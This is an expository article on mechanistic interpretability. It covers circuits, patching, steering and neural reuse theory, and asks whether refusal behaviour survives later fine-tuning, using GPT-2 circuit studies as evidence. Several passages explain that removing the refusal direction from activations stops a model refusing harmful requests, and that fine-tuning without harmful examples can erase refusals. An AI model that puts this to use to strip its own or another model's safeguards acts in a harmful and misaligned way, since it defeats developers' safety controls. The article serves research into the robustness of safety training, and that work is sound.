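# Reuse and recombination of circuits in neural networks, and what happens to safety behaviour

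## Background: components, circuits and safety training

Large neural networks use overlapping sets of internal parts to solve different tasks. When developers train a finished network further, the new training often redirects existing parts and builds comparatively little from scratch. Researchers study this reuse in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Reuse matters for AI safety because much of the safety behaviour of chat assistants (observable behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request) comes from late training that acts on parts already used for other tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models with publicly downloadable weights, most of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because the methods require reading and overwriting a model's internal activations.

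### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For example, a head can copy information about a name near the beginning of a sentence to a position at the end. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block consists of simple units called neurons and works on each position separately.

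These blocks do not hand their results straight to the next block. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every head and MLP block reads from it and adds its own output to it. With $x$ for the stream as it enters a layer, the update is

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

if one leaves out some rescaling steps, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do in their survey of the field.

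Each component adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences of this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Whatever an early head adds stays in the stream until a later component writes its negative, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 20 directly. Multiplying the matrix the earlier component uses to write by the matrix the later one uses to read gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the two are coupled. Further training can therefore connect two distant components by changing how one writes or how the other reads.

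Many signals also have to share the stream. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Because the signals share the same space, a change made for one task can disturb another.

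### Circuits

A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. The number of components in a model depends heavily on which kind is counted. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of the models they studied.

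A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that causally accounts for a behaviour on a given set of inputs. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced that circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. The definition specifies a set of inputs because a component can do one thing on sentences about names and something else on computer code, so a circuit found on the first kind of text may not explain what the model does on the second.

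Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by disabling every connection outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, express this as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score on the task, $b$ is the whole model's score on normal inputs and $b'$ is the whole model's score on altered inputs that call for a different answer. A value near 1 means the circuit does about as well as the whole model. They looked for circuits that reached 0.85 with one or two per cent of the connections.

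### Ablation and activation patching

The crudest way to test whether a component matters is to remove its contribution, or ablate it, and see what breaks. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. They instead used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name plays which role and keeps whatever such sentences have in common.

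Ablation removes everything a component contributes, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective. Take two sentences that differ in a single name:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to (*Mary*)
- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to (*John*)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The clean run processes the first sentence and stores the activations. The corrupted run processes the second sentence. The patched run processes the second sentence again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "Mary", that component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

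A common measure is the logit difference, which is the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John", before the scores are converted into probabilities. Suppose the difference is +3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and patching one head into the corrupted run raises it to −1.75. The patch has recovered 1.75 of the 7 points between the two runs, an effect of 0.25.

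The experiment can also be run in reverse, by copying activations from the corrupted sentence into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations in shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted ones in shows which are necessary for it. If a behaviour requires two heads together, restoring only one achieves nothing, but damaging either breaks it. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging only one does not break it. This second case is common enough to cause problems. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when an ablation silences the heads that normally supply the name, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. A component can therefore look dispensable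 in an ablation even though it contributes to the behaviour in an ordinary run.

What patching finds also depends on how the two sentences differ. The pair above picks out components that track which of the two people is the giver. If a third name, say Sally, replaces the second "John", then "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely, and patching picks out components that track the repetition of a name. Neither experiment detects a component that responds identically to both sentences, such as one that registers only that a name should come next. The method of corrupting the input also matters. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another subject. They recommend swapping, because noise puts the model in states that it never enters on real text.

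*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats it as a standard error to conclude that components are the mechanism behind an answer because changing them changed the answer. A successful patch establishes one way of controlling the behaviour. Other components may control it equally well, and the behaviour might have survived without the ones the researcher chose.

### Testing single connections, and testing them all at once

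Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show which route the information takes. For example, head A might influence the answer only through head B, or it might write to the output directly while B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching isolates the effect of one connection between two components. In Wang and colleagues' version, the model processes the original sentence, but one chosen receiver gets the output that head A produced on the other sentence. All other heads between head A and the receiver keep their original values. The model then recomputes everything after the receiver, so any change in the answer must have come through the connection from head A to the receiver.

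In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to whole sets of paths and found that a simple circuit diagram can leave out important paths. They tested the textbook account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. A score of 100 per cent means that the account reproduces the model's loss on every example, and 0 means that it does no better than assuming the heads are irrelevant. The textbook paths scored 28.2 per cent in a two-layer model, and adding some paths that the account had left out raised the score to 48.6 per cent.

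Testing connections one by one is slow. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 of them, and each needs its own run. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together from gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if some internal value changed slightly. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L,$$

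where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and the corrupted input and $\nabla_v L$ is the sensitivity of the error $L$ to the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model supply every term, for every connection.

EAP's estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly near the clean input, so it fails where the gradient is close to zero even though a full swap would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs (five in their experiments) and called the method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP, though circuits found by actual patching were sometimes more faithful than both. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the variant of EAP-IG that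 interpolates between inputs scored better than plain EAP in all eleven columns of one comparison. The speed of these estimates matters most when following a circuit through training, because the search must be repeated at every saved checkpoint. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used EAP-IG for this purpose, while acknowledging that slower methods are more accurate.

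It is still unclear how far these estimates can be trusted. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) find that most of the simple gradient method's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that the error has almost no correlation with the curvature of the patched component itself. They propose a second-order correction, which cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Disagreement between methods is more worrying for comparisons between models. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, on the same tasks and found that the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Researchers who claim that fine-tuning changed a circuit or left it intact therefore need to name the method they used to find it.

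### Directions and steering

Some behaviours are easier to find as a direction in the residual stream than as a list of components. A direction is a vector whose presence goes with a concept or behaviour, and the simplest recipe for one is a difference of means. Collect one set of prompts that show the property and another set that lack it, record the stream at the same layer and position for each prompt, average each set and subtract:

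$$d = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{property present}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{property absent}).$$

With harmful and harmless requests as the two sets, the recipe yields the refusal direction, which has become central to work on safety.

The subtraction keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are also longer, $d$ partly reflects length. A direction that separates two sets of prompts well may also have no effect on the output. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a classifier trained on activations does not show that the model uses what the classifier detects.

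Steering tests whether a direction $d$ causally affects the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d$. If the model starts to refuse harmless requests, the later components respond to $d$ as the hypothesis predicts. The opposite intervention removes from $x$ its component along $d$. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the refusals depended on that direction. A large $\alpha$ can push activations far outside their normal range, so it makes sense to check that the output is still coherent. Steering also doesn't show which components write the direction in ordinary use and which ones read it. Identifying them requires patching.

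### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is the base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the base model on example conversations with good replies, still by next-token prediction.

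Preference optimisation works with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which human or automated judges prefer. A widespread method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

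In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring system might be a second model trained on human preferences or a program that checks mathematical answers. Developers vary the order of training stages, repeat some or leave some out. If the weights are public, anyone can specialise the model by training it further on medical notes, legal text or a company's own code.

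Much of that later specialisation uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. The correction usually has far fewer parameters than the model, and developers can store it separately, remove it or add it permanently to $W$.

Models learn to refuse mainly in the middle stages of this sequence. Pretraining does not target refusal, although web text contains refusals and base models sometimes produce them. Supervised fine-tuning supplies examples of declined requests. Preference optimisation can train the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Reinforcement learning can reward the same distinctions. The specialisation that follows often includes no refusals, and whoever runs it may not have considered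 them. Yet it adjusts the same network, whose heads and MLP blocks write to the same crowded stream. If this later training works by redirecting existing parts, it could also affect the behaviour those parts supported.

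## What counts as reuse, repurposing and recombination

Cognitive scientists also ask whether a brain circuit that takes on a new job keeps its old one. In *Neural reuse*, Michael Anderson (2010) proposes a theory that evolution and development put circuits established for one purpose to further uses, "often without losing their original functions". Broca's area, for example, has long been associated with speech, but it is also active when people prepare a movement, imagine one or recognise someone else's.

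In an earlier statement of the theory, *Massive redeployment, exaptation, and the functional integration of cognitive operations*, Anderson (2007) argued that a brain area serves several cognitive functions and does the same thing for each. A strict localist would say that the area serves only one function, and a holist would say that it serves several but does something different for each. Anderson later called the single low-level operation that a circuit performs its "working" and the several purposes it serves its "uses".

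For his 2010 paper, Anderson pooled 1,469 brain-imaging experiments from eleven task domains, such as vision, language and memory. Of the 968 small regions of cortex that were active in at least one experiment, 91.8 per cent were active in two or more domains. This is good evidence that tasks share regions, but imaging does not show whether a shared region does the same thing each time. Anderson thinks it does, though he admits that he has no direct evidence. He argues that a circuit with fixed connections does one specific thing when activated, as a gear does, and that no one has seen brain circuits rewire themselves in the seconds it takes to switch tasks. He also points out that language, a recent ability, uses more widely scattered areas than perception does. If circuits could change roles easily, he argues, the brain would recruit neighbouring ones and save on long-distance wiring.

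Toskos Dils and Flusberg (2010) objected that the theory treats a circuit's working as fixed, when the circuit's input may shape that working. There is also evidence that new uses can displace old ones. *From Action to Cognition* describes a comparison of people with different levels of literacy, which found that learning to read gradually encroached on face-sensitive areas in the left hemisphere. In *After Phrenology* (2014), Anderson himself asked neuroscientists to reconsider the idea that each brain region has one fundamental computation.

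### What carries over to artificial networks

Anderson's distinction between a working and its uses carries over well to neural networks. So does the finding that the combination of active brain regions distinguishes kinds of task better than individual regions do. Anderson also contrasts a hi-fi system, where one can replace the tape deck without affecting the radio, with a boom-box, where the two share chips and a change that improves the radio may alter the tape player. Similarly, when a language model's tasks share attention heads, a change that improves one task may alter another.

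His reasons for expecting fixed workings carry over less well. The argument that brains favour short connections has no counterpart in a transformer, where a late head can read the output of any earlier layer through the residual stream, however far back it is. Evolution also penalises changes that ruin old abilities, because a species has to go on seeing and moving while it acquires new ones, and fine-tuning has no such constraint. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, lowers the error on whatever data the developer supplies, and in full fine-tuning it can change every weight to do so. If the data contain no harmful requests, a model can lose its refusals without any increase in the training error. Developers can add a penalty for departing from the old model or mix in old examples, but they have to choose to do so.

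### Two questions about reuse

People who say that a network reuses a component may mean that two tasks share it in one finished model, or that it still serves a purpose after further training. These claims need different evidence. Let $h$ be what the component reads from the residual stream, $c_\theta(h)$ what it writes, and $r$ everything else in the stream. The model's output is then

$$y = D_\theta\big(c_\theta(h),\, r\big),$$

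where $D_\theta$ stands for all the later computation and $\theta$ for the weights.

In one fixed model, $\theta$ is the same for every task, so the component applies the same mathematical map to whatever it receives. Only $h$ and $r$ can differ between tasks, and a difference in $r$ alone can give the same output a different effect. Anderson's argument about fixed connections therefore holds exactly, but it proves little, because a complicated map can treat names and numbers so differently that calling it one operation is not very informative.

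Training can change both $c_\theta$ and $D_\theta$. It can also change the typical input $h$, because it changes earlier components too. Anderson accepts that a circuit's function changes when its connections do, so Anderson's argument doesn't guarantee that a circuit will keep its function through training. Evidence that two tasks share a head in a finished model therefore doesn't show that the head will do the same thing after further training.

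### Overlap, and what it leaves open

Overlap is the weakest claim. Two circuits overlap if some components belong to both, and the usual measure is the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and two tasks each have a circuit of 10 heads, 6 of them shared. The circuits contain $10 + 10 - 6 = 14$ different heads, so $J = 6/14$, or about 0.43.

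Whether 0.43 is high depends on what chance would produce. If someone drew both circuits at random, each of the 10 heads in the first would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the second, so the expected number of shared heads is 1, which gives $J = 1/19$, or about 0.05. The probability of sharing 6 or more is about 3 in 100,000.

But random draws from the whole model are too easy a standard to beat. If circuits of this kind only ever use 25 of the 100 heads, perhaps because the others sit in the wrong layers, chance alone gives 4 shared heads and a $J$ of 0.25. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated five heads selected for their attention pattern in OLMo 1B, a model with a billion parameters. This cut the model's accuracy at continuing sequences such as days and months by 81 percentage points, but ablating random heads from the same layers also cut it by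 57.5 points on average. Those layers are at the start of the network, where almost any damage lowers performance, so heads from them will appear in the circuits of many unrelated tasks. A fair comparison uses random heads from the same layers as the circuit.

Circuit size also affects $J$. A 10-head circuit that lies entirely inside a 40-head one has a $J$ of only 0.25, even though the larger circuit reuses all of it, so it helps to report the share of each circuit that lies in the other. Researchers should also allow for noise in the search for circuits, since Li and Subramani's two methods agreed at only 0.23 on the same tasks.

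Even when two circuits overlap completely, the shared parts can do different things in each task. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, used an evolutionary search to build simulated agents with two interneurons, the neurons between the sensors and the motors. The best agent could catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines, and could also balance a pole, scoring about 95 per cent on each task. Its weights stayed fixed, and it received no signal indicating which task it faced. Each task needs at least two interneurons, so the circuits overlapped completely, with a $J$ of 1 for the interneurons. Yet agents evolved for one task performed no better than random, or only slightly better, on the other. During one phase of each task, the interneurons' activity was identical, but the agent's behaviour differed because of preceding events and its surroundings.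 It tracked a circle in one task and kept a pole swinging in a different part of its visual field in the other. A transformer has no body, but the effect of a head's output can likewise depend on what else is in the residual stream.

### Testing for more than overlap

Functional reuse requires that a shared component perform the same operation in both tasks. To test this within one model, a researcher first ablates the component on each task and checks that performance on both drops more than when random heads in the same layers are ablated. The researcher then compares what the component responds to and what it writes in each task. The proposed operation should also lead to a testable prediction. For example, if a head seems to copy whichever name it attends to, patching in its output from a sentence about Sally should raise the score for "Sally" in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues made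 this kind of head-by-head comparison between the name-completion circuit and a circuit for questions about coloured objects.

What a head attends to isn't enough to establish what it does. In Pythia 1B, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively to the correct name in the name-completion task. They looked like name-copying heads, but ablating them raised accuracy by 7 points. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name instead lowered it by 33 points. Ablating both sets lowered it by 53 points, and the model then tended to rank the wrong name above the right one. So the name-attending heads did contribute, but ablating them alone would not have shown it. This result comes from a single-author preprint and deserves replication. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in only 57 per cent of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with Wang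 and colleagues' detailed account of how the model solves the task.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, are open to a similar objection. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things that people tend to combine when they say that a network represents something. An internal state may carry information, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can process, and later stages may use it. The retina's output, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain can't easily do so without further processing. A probe that detects harmful requests could keep detecting them after later training had stopped the rest of the model from acting on that information.

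A component or direction has been repurposed if it is still present after training but has a different effect on behaviour. Testing for this requires the model from before training and the model from after. The researcher first checks that the component still responds to the same inputs and writes much the same output, or that the direction still separates the same sets of prompts. The researcher then applies the same intervention to both models, such as adding the scaled direction $\alpha d$ to the residual stream at the same layer. If the intervention changes the later model's behaviour in a way that it does not change the earlier model's, the component or direction has been repurposed. For example, a direction would count as repurposed if adding it makes a reasoning model backtrack but does not affect the base model from which the reasoning model was trained.

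Researchers can also test whether a new behaviour depends on a change in a component's output by running both models on the same prompt and patching that output from the earlier model into the later one. If the behaviour persists, it did not depend on such a change, and the explanation must lie elsewhere in the model. This test works only if the two models use roughly the same coordinates for their activations, which is a reasonable assumption after light fine-tuning but a riskier one after long training.

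In recombination, existing components produce a different behaviour because the connections between them are new or have changed in strength. Anderson expects this to be common in the brain, where a circuit could acquire a new use just by gaining functional connections to new partners. In a transformer the idea is harder to pin down, because a connection has no weights of its own. It consists of the virtual weights $W_B W_A$, the product of component B's reading matrix and component A's writing matrix, so training can strengthen it only by changing A or B. Suppose training adds a small correction $uv^\top$ to B's reading matrix, as LoRA might:

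$$(W_B + uv^\top)\,W_A = W_B W_A + u\,(v^\top W_A).$$

B now receives an extra signal from A, proportional to how strongly A writes along $v$. The signal B receives from any other component C is unchanged only if C writes nothing along $v$ ($v^\top W_C = 0$). If this holds for every such C, training can be described as adding a connection without changing what else B does. In a crowded stream, many components write at least a little along any given direction, so the difference between recombining components and altering them is a matter of degree.

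To establish recombination, researchers should show three things: components A and B already did their present work before training, the path from A to B carries little of the effect in the earlier model but much of it in the later one, and undoing the change to that path removes the new behaviour. Path patching can provide evidence for the second. Researchers can also freeze the earlier model, train only the connection between A and B, and see whether the new behaviour appears. If it does, the existing parts were sufficient, although ordinary training may have produced the behaviour differently.

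### Components with more than one job

All of these tests assume that a researcher can say what a component does. A component's function includes what it responds to, what it writes and what later components do with the result, whereas Anderson's "working" covers only what the component itself does with its input. Two closely studied attention heads illustrate how much the result of a test depends on how the component is described.

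*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that take an item in an ordered sequence and raise the score of the next one, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "January" to "February". The researchers tested the weights directly. They counted a head as a successor head if it scored the next item above every other item of the same kind for more than half of the tokens in their set, which included days, months and numbers. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

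The best successor head in Pythia-1.4B does more than succession. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 passages from its training data and removed the head's direct contribution to the output wherever it was helping to predict the next token. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the reduction in error they attributed to the head. Acronyms, copying and predicting a later item in a sequence made up about a third, and 28.7 per cent fell into none of these categories. In the acronym cases, the head attends to a word such as "Defense" when the next token is "OSD".

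It isn't obvious how many functions that makes. Predicting a later item may be the same operation as predicting the next one, because the head's weights favour everything further along the sequence over everything before it. Predicting acronyms is harder to explain as part of that operation. Gould and colleagues call the head interpretably polysemantic, meaning that it performs several distinct functions that a person can understand. A researcher who had tested it only on days and months would have called it a successor head, which describes well under half of what it contributes. Xu later tried to find heads for succession from their attention patterns, with weak results. In Pythia 1B, ablating the selected heads lowered performance by 38 points, against an average of 21 for random heads in the same layers, with a very wide spread. In OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its parameters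 for each token, the drop was 2 points. Xu did not use Gould and colleagues' weight test, so these results are better evidence about searching by attention pattern than about whether successor heads exist in these models.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, two apparently separate functions turned out to be the same. Earlier studies had found attention heads that push against the correct answer, called negative name movers in the name-completion task and anti-induction heads in work on repeated sequences. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head, head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, and found that a single operation explains both labels. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love", and lowering its score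 makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether. On ordinary web text, copy suppression alone reproduced 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The rest is unexplained, so the head may have minor roles too.

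The number of tasks in which a component appears is an unreliable count of its functions. Brain imaging has a similar problem. In a review that Anderson quotes, Cabeza and Nyberg observed that researchers usually attributed activity in the same area to attention in attention studies, to perception in perception studies and to working memory in working memory studies. Anderson compares finding an area's role to filling a square in a crossword, where the letter has to fit every word that crosses it. Anyone who claims that a head kept its function through fine-tuning ought to specify which description of the function they mean and on what range of text it was checked.

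### Superposition

Single neurons are harder still, because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being a number that ends in 6. Two neurons could give two features a neuron each. To fit in a third, the network can place the three at 120 degrees to one another:

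$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

All three features use the first neuron, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ also use the second. When only $f_2$ is active, measuring how much of $f_1$ is present gives $f_1 \cdot f_2 = -\tfrac12$, which the network can discard by ignoring negative values. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active, the measurement gives ½ instead of 1. The arrangement works well if features rarely occur together, as is the case for most features in language.

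Gould and colleagues found what looks like a small case of this in Pythia-1.4B. The feature for numbers ending in 6 seemed to be spread across at least two neurons in the first MLP block, though they also found individual neurons that were surprisingly easy to interpret.

Superposition makes neuron overlap a less reliable sign of shared function. Two tasks can use the same neuron without sharing a feature, for example if one needs only $f_1$ and the other needs only $f_2$. A feature can also survive further training while the neurons that carry it change, as long as later components still detect the feature in the new pattern. And if training changes what the first neuron writes in order to strengthen $f_1$, it also changes the effects of $f_2$ and $f_3$, whether or not the training data contain them.

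### Two arguments about safety behaviour

The idea of reuse supports opposite expectations about what later training does to safety behaviour. Both arguments below are reconstructions of reasoning that usually stays implicit, and neither is a quotation of anyone's position. The argument for persistence is:

1. Later training mostly reuses the circuits a model already has.
2. Reused parts keep the functions they had.
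3. Safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rests on parts of this kind.
4. Therefore safety behaviour persists through later training.

The argument for fragility is:

1. Safety behaviour depends on its parts, and also on what triggers them and what they connect to.
2. Later training changes exactly those triggers and connections.
3. A large enough change to either can stop the behaviour while every part remains intact.
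4. Therefore safety behaviour can fail with its parts intact.

The persistence argument depends on what "functions" means in its second premise. If a part's function includes what later components do with its output, the premise already asserts most of the conclusion, and supporting it requires testing the whole path from the harmful request to the refusal. If the word refers only to the part's own workings, the premise is easier to defend, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a head might keep detecting harmful requests after the later layers had stopped responding to it. *Neural reuse and cognitive homology* (2010) draws the same distinction for the brain, where a structure can lose some of its uses while its workings stay fixed.

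The fragility argument is easier to establish because its conclusion is weaker. One clear case would prove that safety behaviour *can* fail in this way, but it wouldn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such a failure. That depends on the second premise, which is an empirical claim about particular training data. Training on medical notes might change many connections but leave the ones that matter for refusal nearly unchanged. Redundancy could also protect the behaviour. If several routes lead from a harmful request to a refusal, as backup heads provide several routes to the right name in GPT-2 small, weakening one may have little visible effect. However, crowded directions and shared neurons make side effects likely even when the new data are unrelated to safety, and those side effects may not be harmless.

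The arguments for persistence and for fragility also both assume that the parts survive. When a model stops refusing after further training, a researcher can try to bring the refusals back by restoring the old trigger or a single old connection. If either repair works, that is evidence for fragility and against persistence. If neither works, the parts themselves may have changed. The behaviour would then have failed, as the fragility argument says it can, but for a different reason than the argument gives.

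## Circuits shared between tasks in one model

The case for expecting safety behaviour to persist starts with the claim that networks reuse existing circuits. Merullo and colleagues provided the first detailed evidence of such reuse inside a finished model. They compared how GPT-2 Medium completes a name with how it states the colour of an object, two tasks that look quite different. They chose this pair because, in their earlier work on the colour task, it had seemed to need the same strategy, which is to pick the right item from a list in the prompt and copy it.

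### Names and colours

The name prompts resemble the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Medium scores the right name above the wrong one every time. To find the circuit, Merullo and colleagues used path patching and worked backwards, from the heads that affect the output directly to the heads that affect those. In the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

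1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads respond to the second "John" and write to the residual stream that this name has appeared before.
2. Inhibition heads read that signal and write one of their own at the last position, which steers attention away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend from the last position to the names and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

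The circuit also contains a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Unlike the negative movers in GPT-2 small, this head attends only to the repeated name, so it lowers the score of the wrong answer. Patching it changes the output more than patching any other head.

In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among them.

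The circuit for colours begins and ends like the one for names. Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the second mention of "pencil", and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The middle step differs in that three content gatherer heads attend from the last position to the object named in the question and pass on which object it is. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to guessing, compared with 49.9 per cent when they blocked randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Both circuits depend on detecting a repetition, but the names circuit uses it to rule out the repeated name, while the colours circuit uses it to locate the object whose colour is the answer.

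The inhibition heads are still active in the colour task. They attend to the listed colours and to the answer from the solved example, and they spread their signal over all of these without favouring the wrong colours. This slightly harms performance. Replacing their output with output from a different prompt improved the score difference by 1 to 3 per cent. The negative mover is almost inactive, with most of its attention on the first token.

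### What 25 of 32 heads amounts to

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage of the search and reported that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. The 32 heads are the union of both circuits, so the 78 per cent is a Jaccard index. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the colour circuit. As a share of each circuit, the overlap is larger, at 25 of 29 heads for names and 25 of 28 for colours.

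They give no chance baseline, but it is easy to calculate. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in all, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would have

$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

heads in common on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.04. Suppose that circuits of this kind could draw on only 100 of the 384 heads. Chance would then supply about 8 common heads, still far below 25. The exact figure of 78 per cent deserves less weight than the gap, because the researchers set the 2 per cent cut-off at the lowest level that took in the components of both circuits. They say themselves that nobody has a settled way to quantify circuit overlap.

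Two other tasks in the same model make a better comparison than random draws. In the first, the model gives a plausible end date for an event ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"). Four of the 18 components in this circuit also belong to the colour circuit, and three belong to the name circuit. In the second, the model names a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in this circuit appear in both the name and colour circuits, and all four are mover heads, which copy the capital out of the representation of the country. MLP blocks do most of the remaining computation in both tasks. These overlaps roughly fit functional reuse, in which tasks share components only where they need the same operation.

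The result weakens in larger models, where Merullo and colleagues compared only the top ten heads that directly affect the output on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the top ten name-completion heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers or negative movers on both tasks, so similar operations may persist in different heads. But that is harder to call reuse of components, and GPT-2 XL is much smaller than current models.

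### Repairing the colour circuit

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. On each colour prompt, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent, and forcing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1 per cent.

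This isn't a usable way to improve the model, because the experimenter has to know which colours are wrong before making the heads attend to them. Part of the gain is also nearly automatic, since a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help when it is made to attend to the wrong answers. The inhibition heads are more informative, because they have little direct effect on the output and must act mostly through the movers. If they work as they do in the name circuit, the movers should now attend less to the wrong colours. That attention fell by 8.7 per cent on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 per cent and the movers' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

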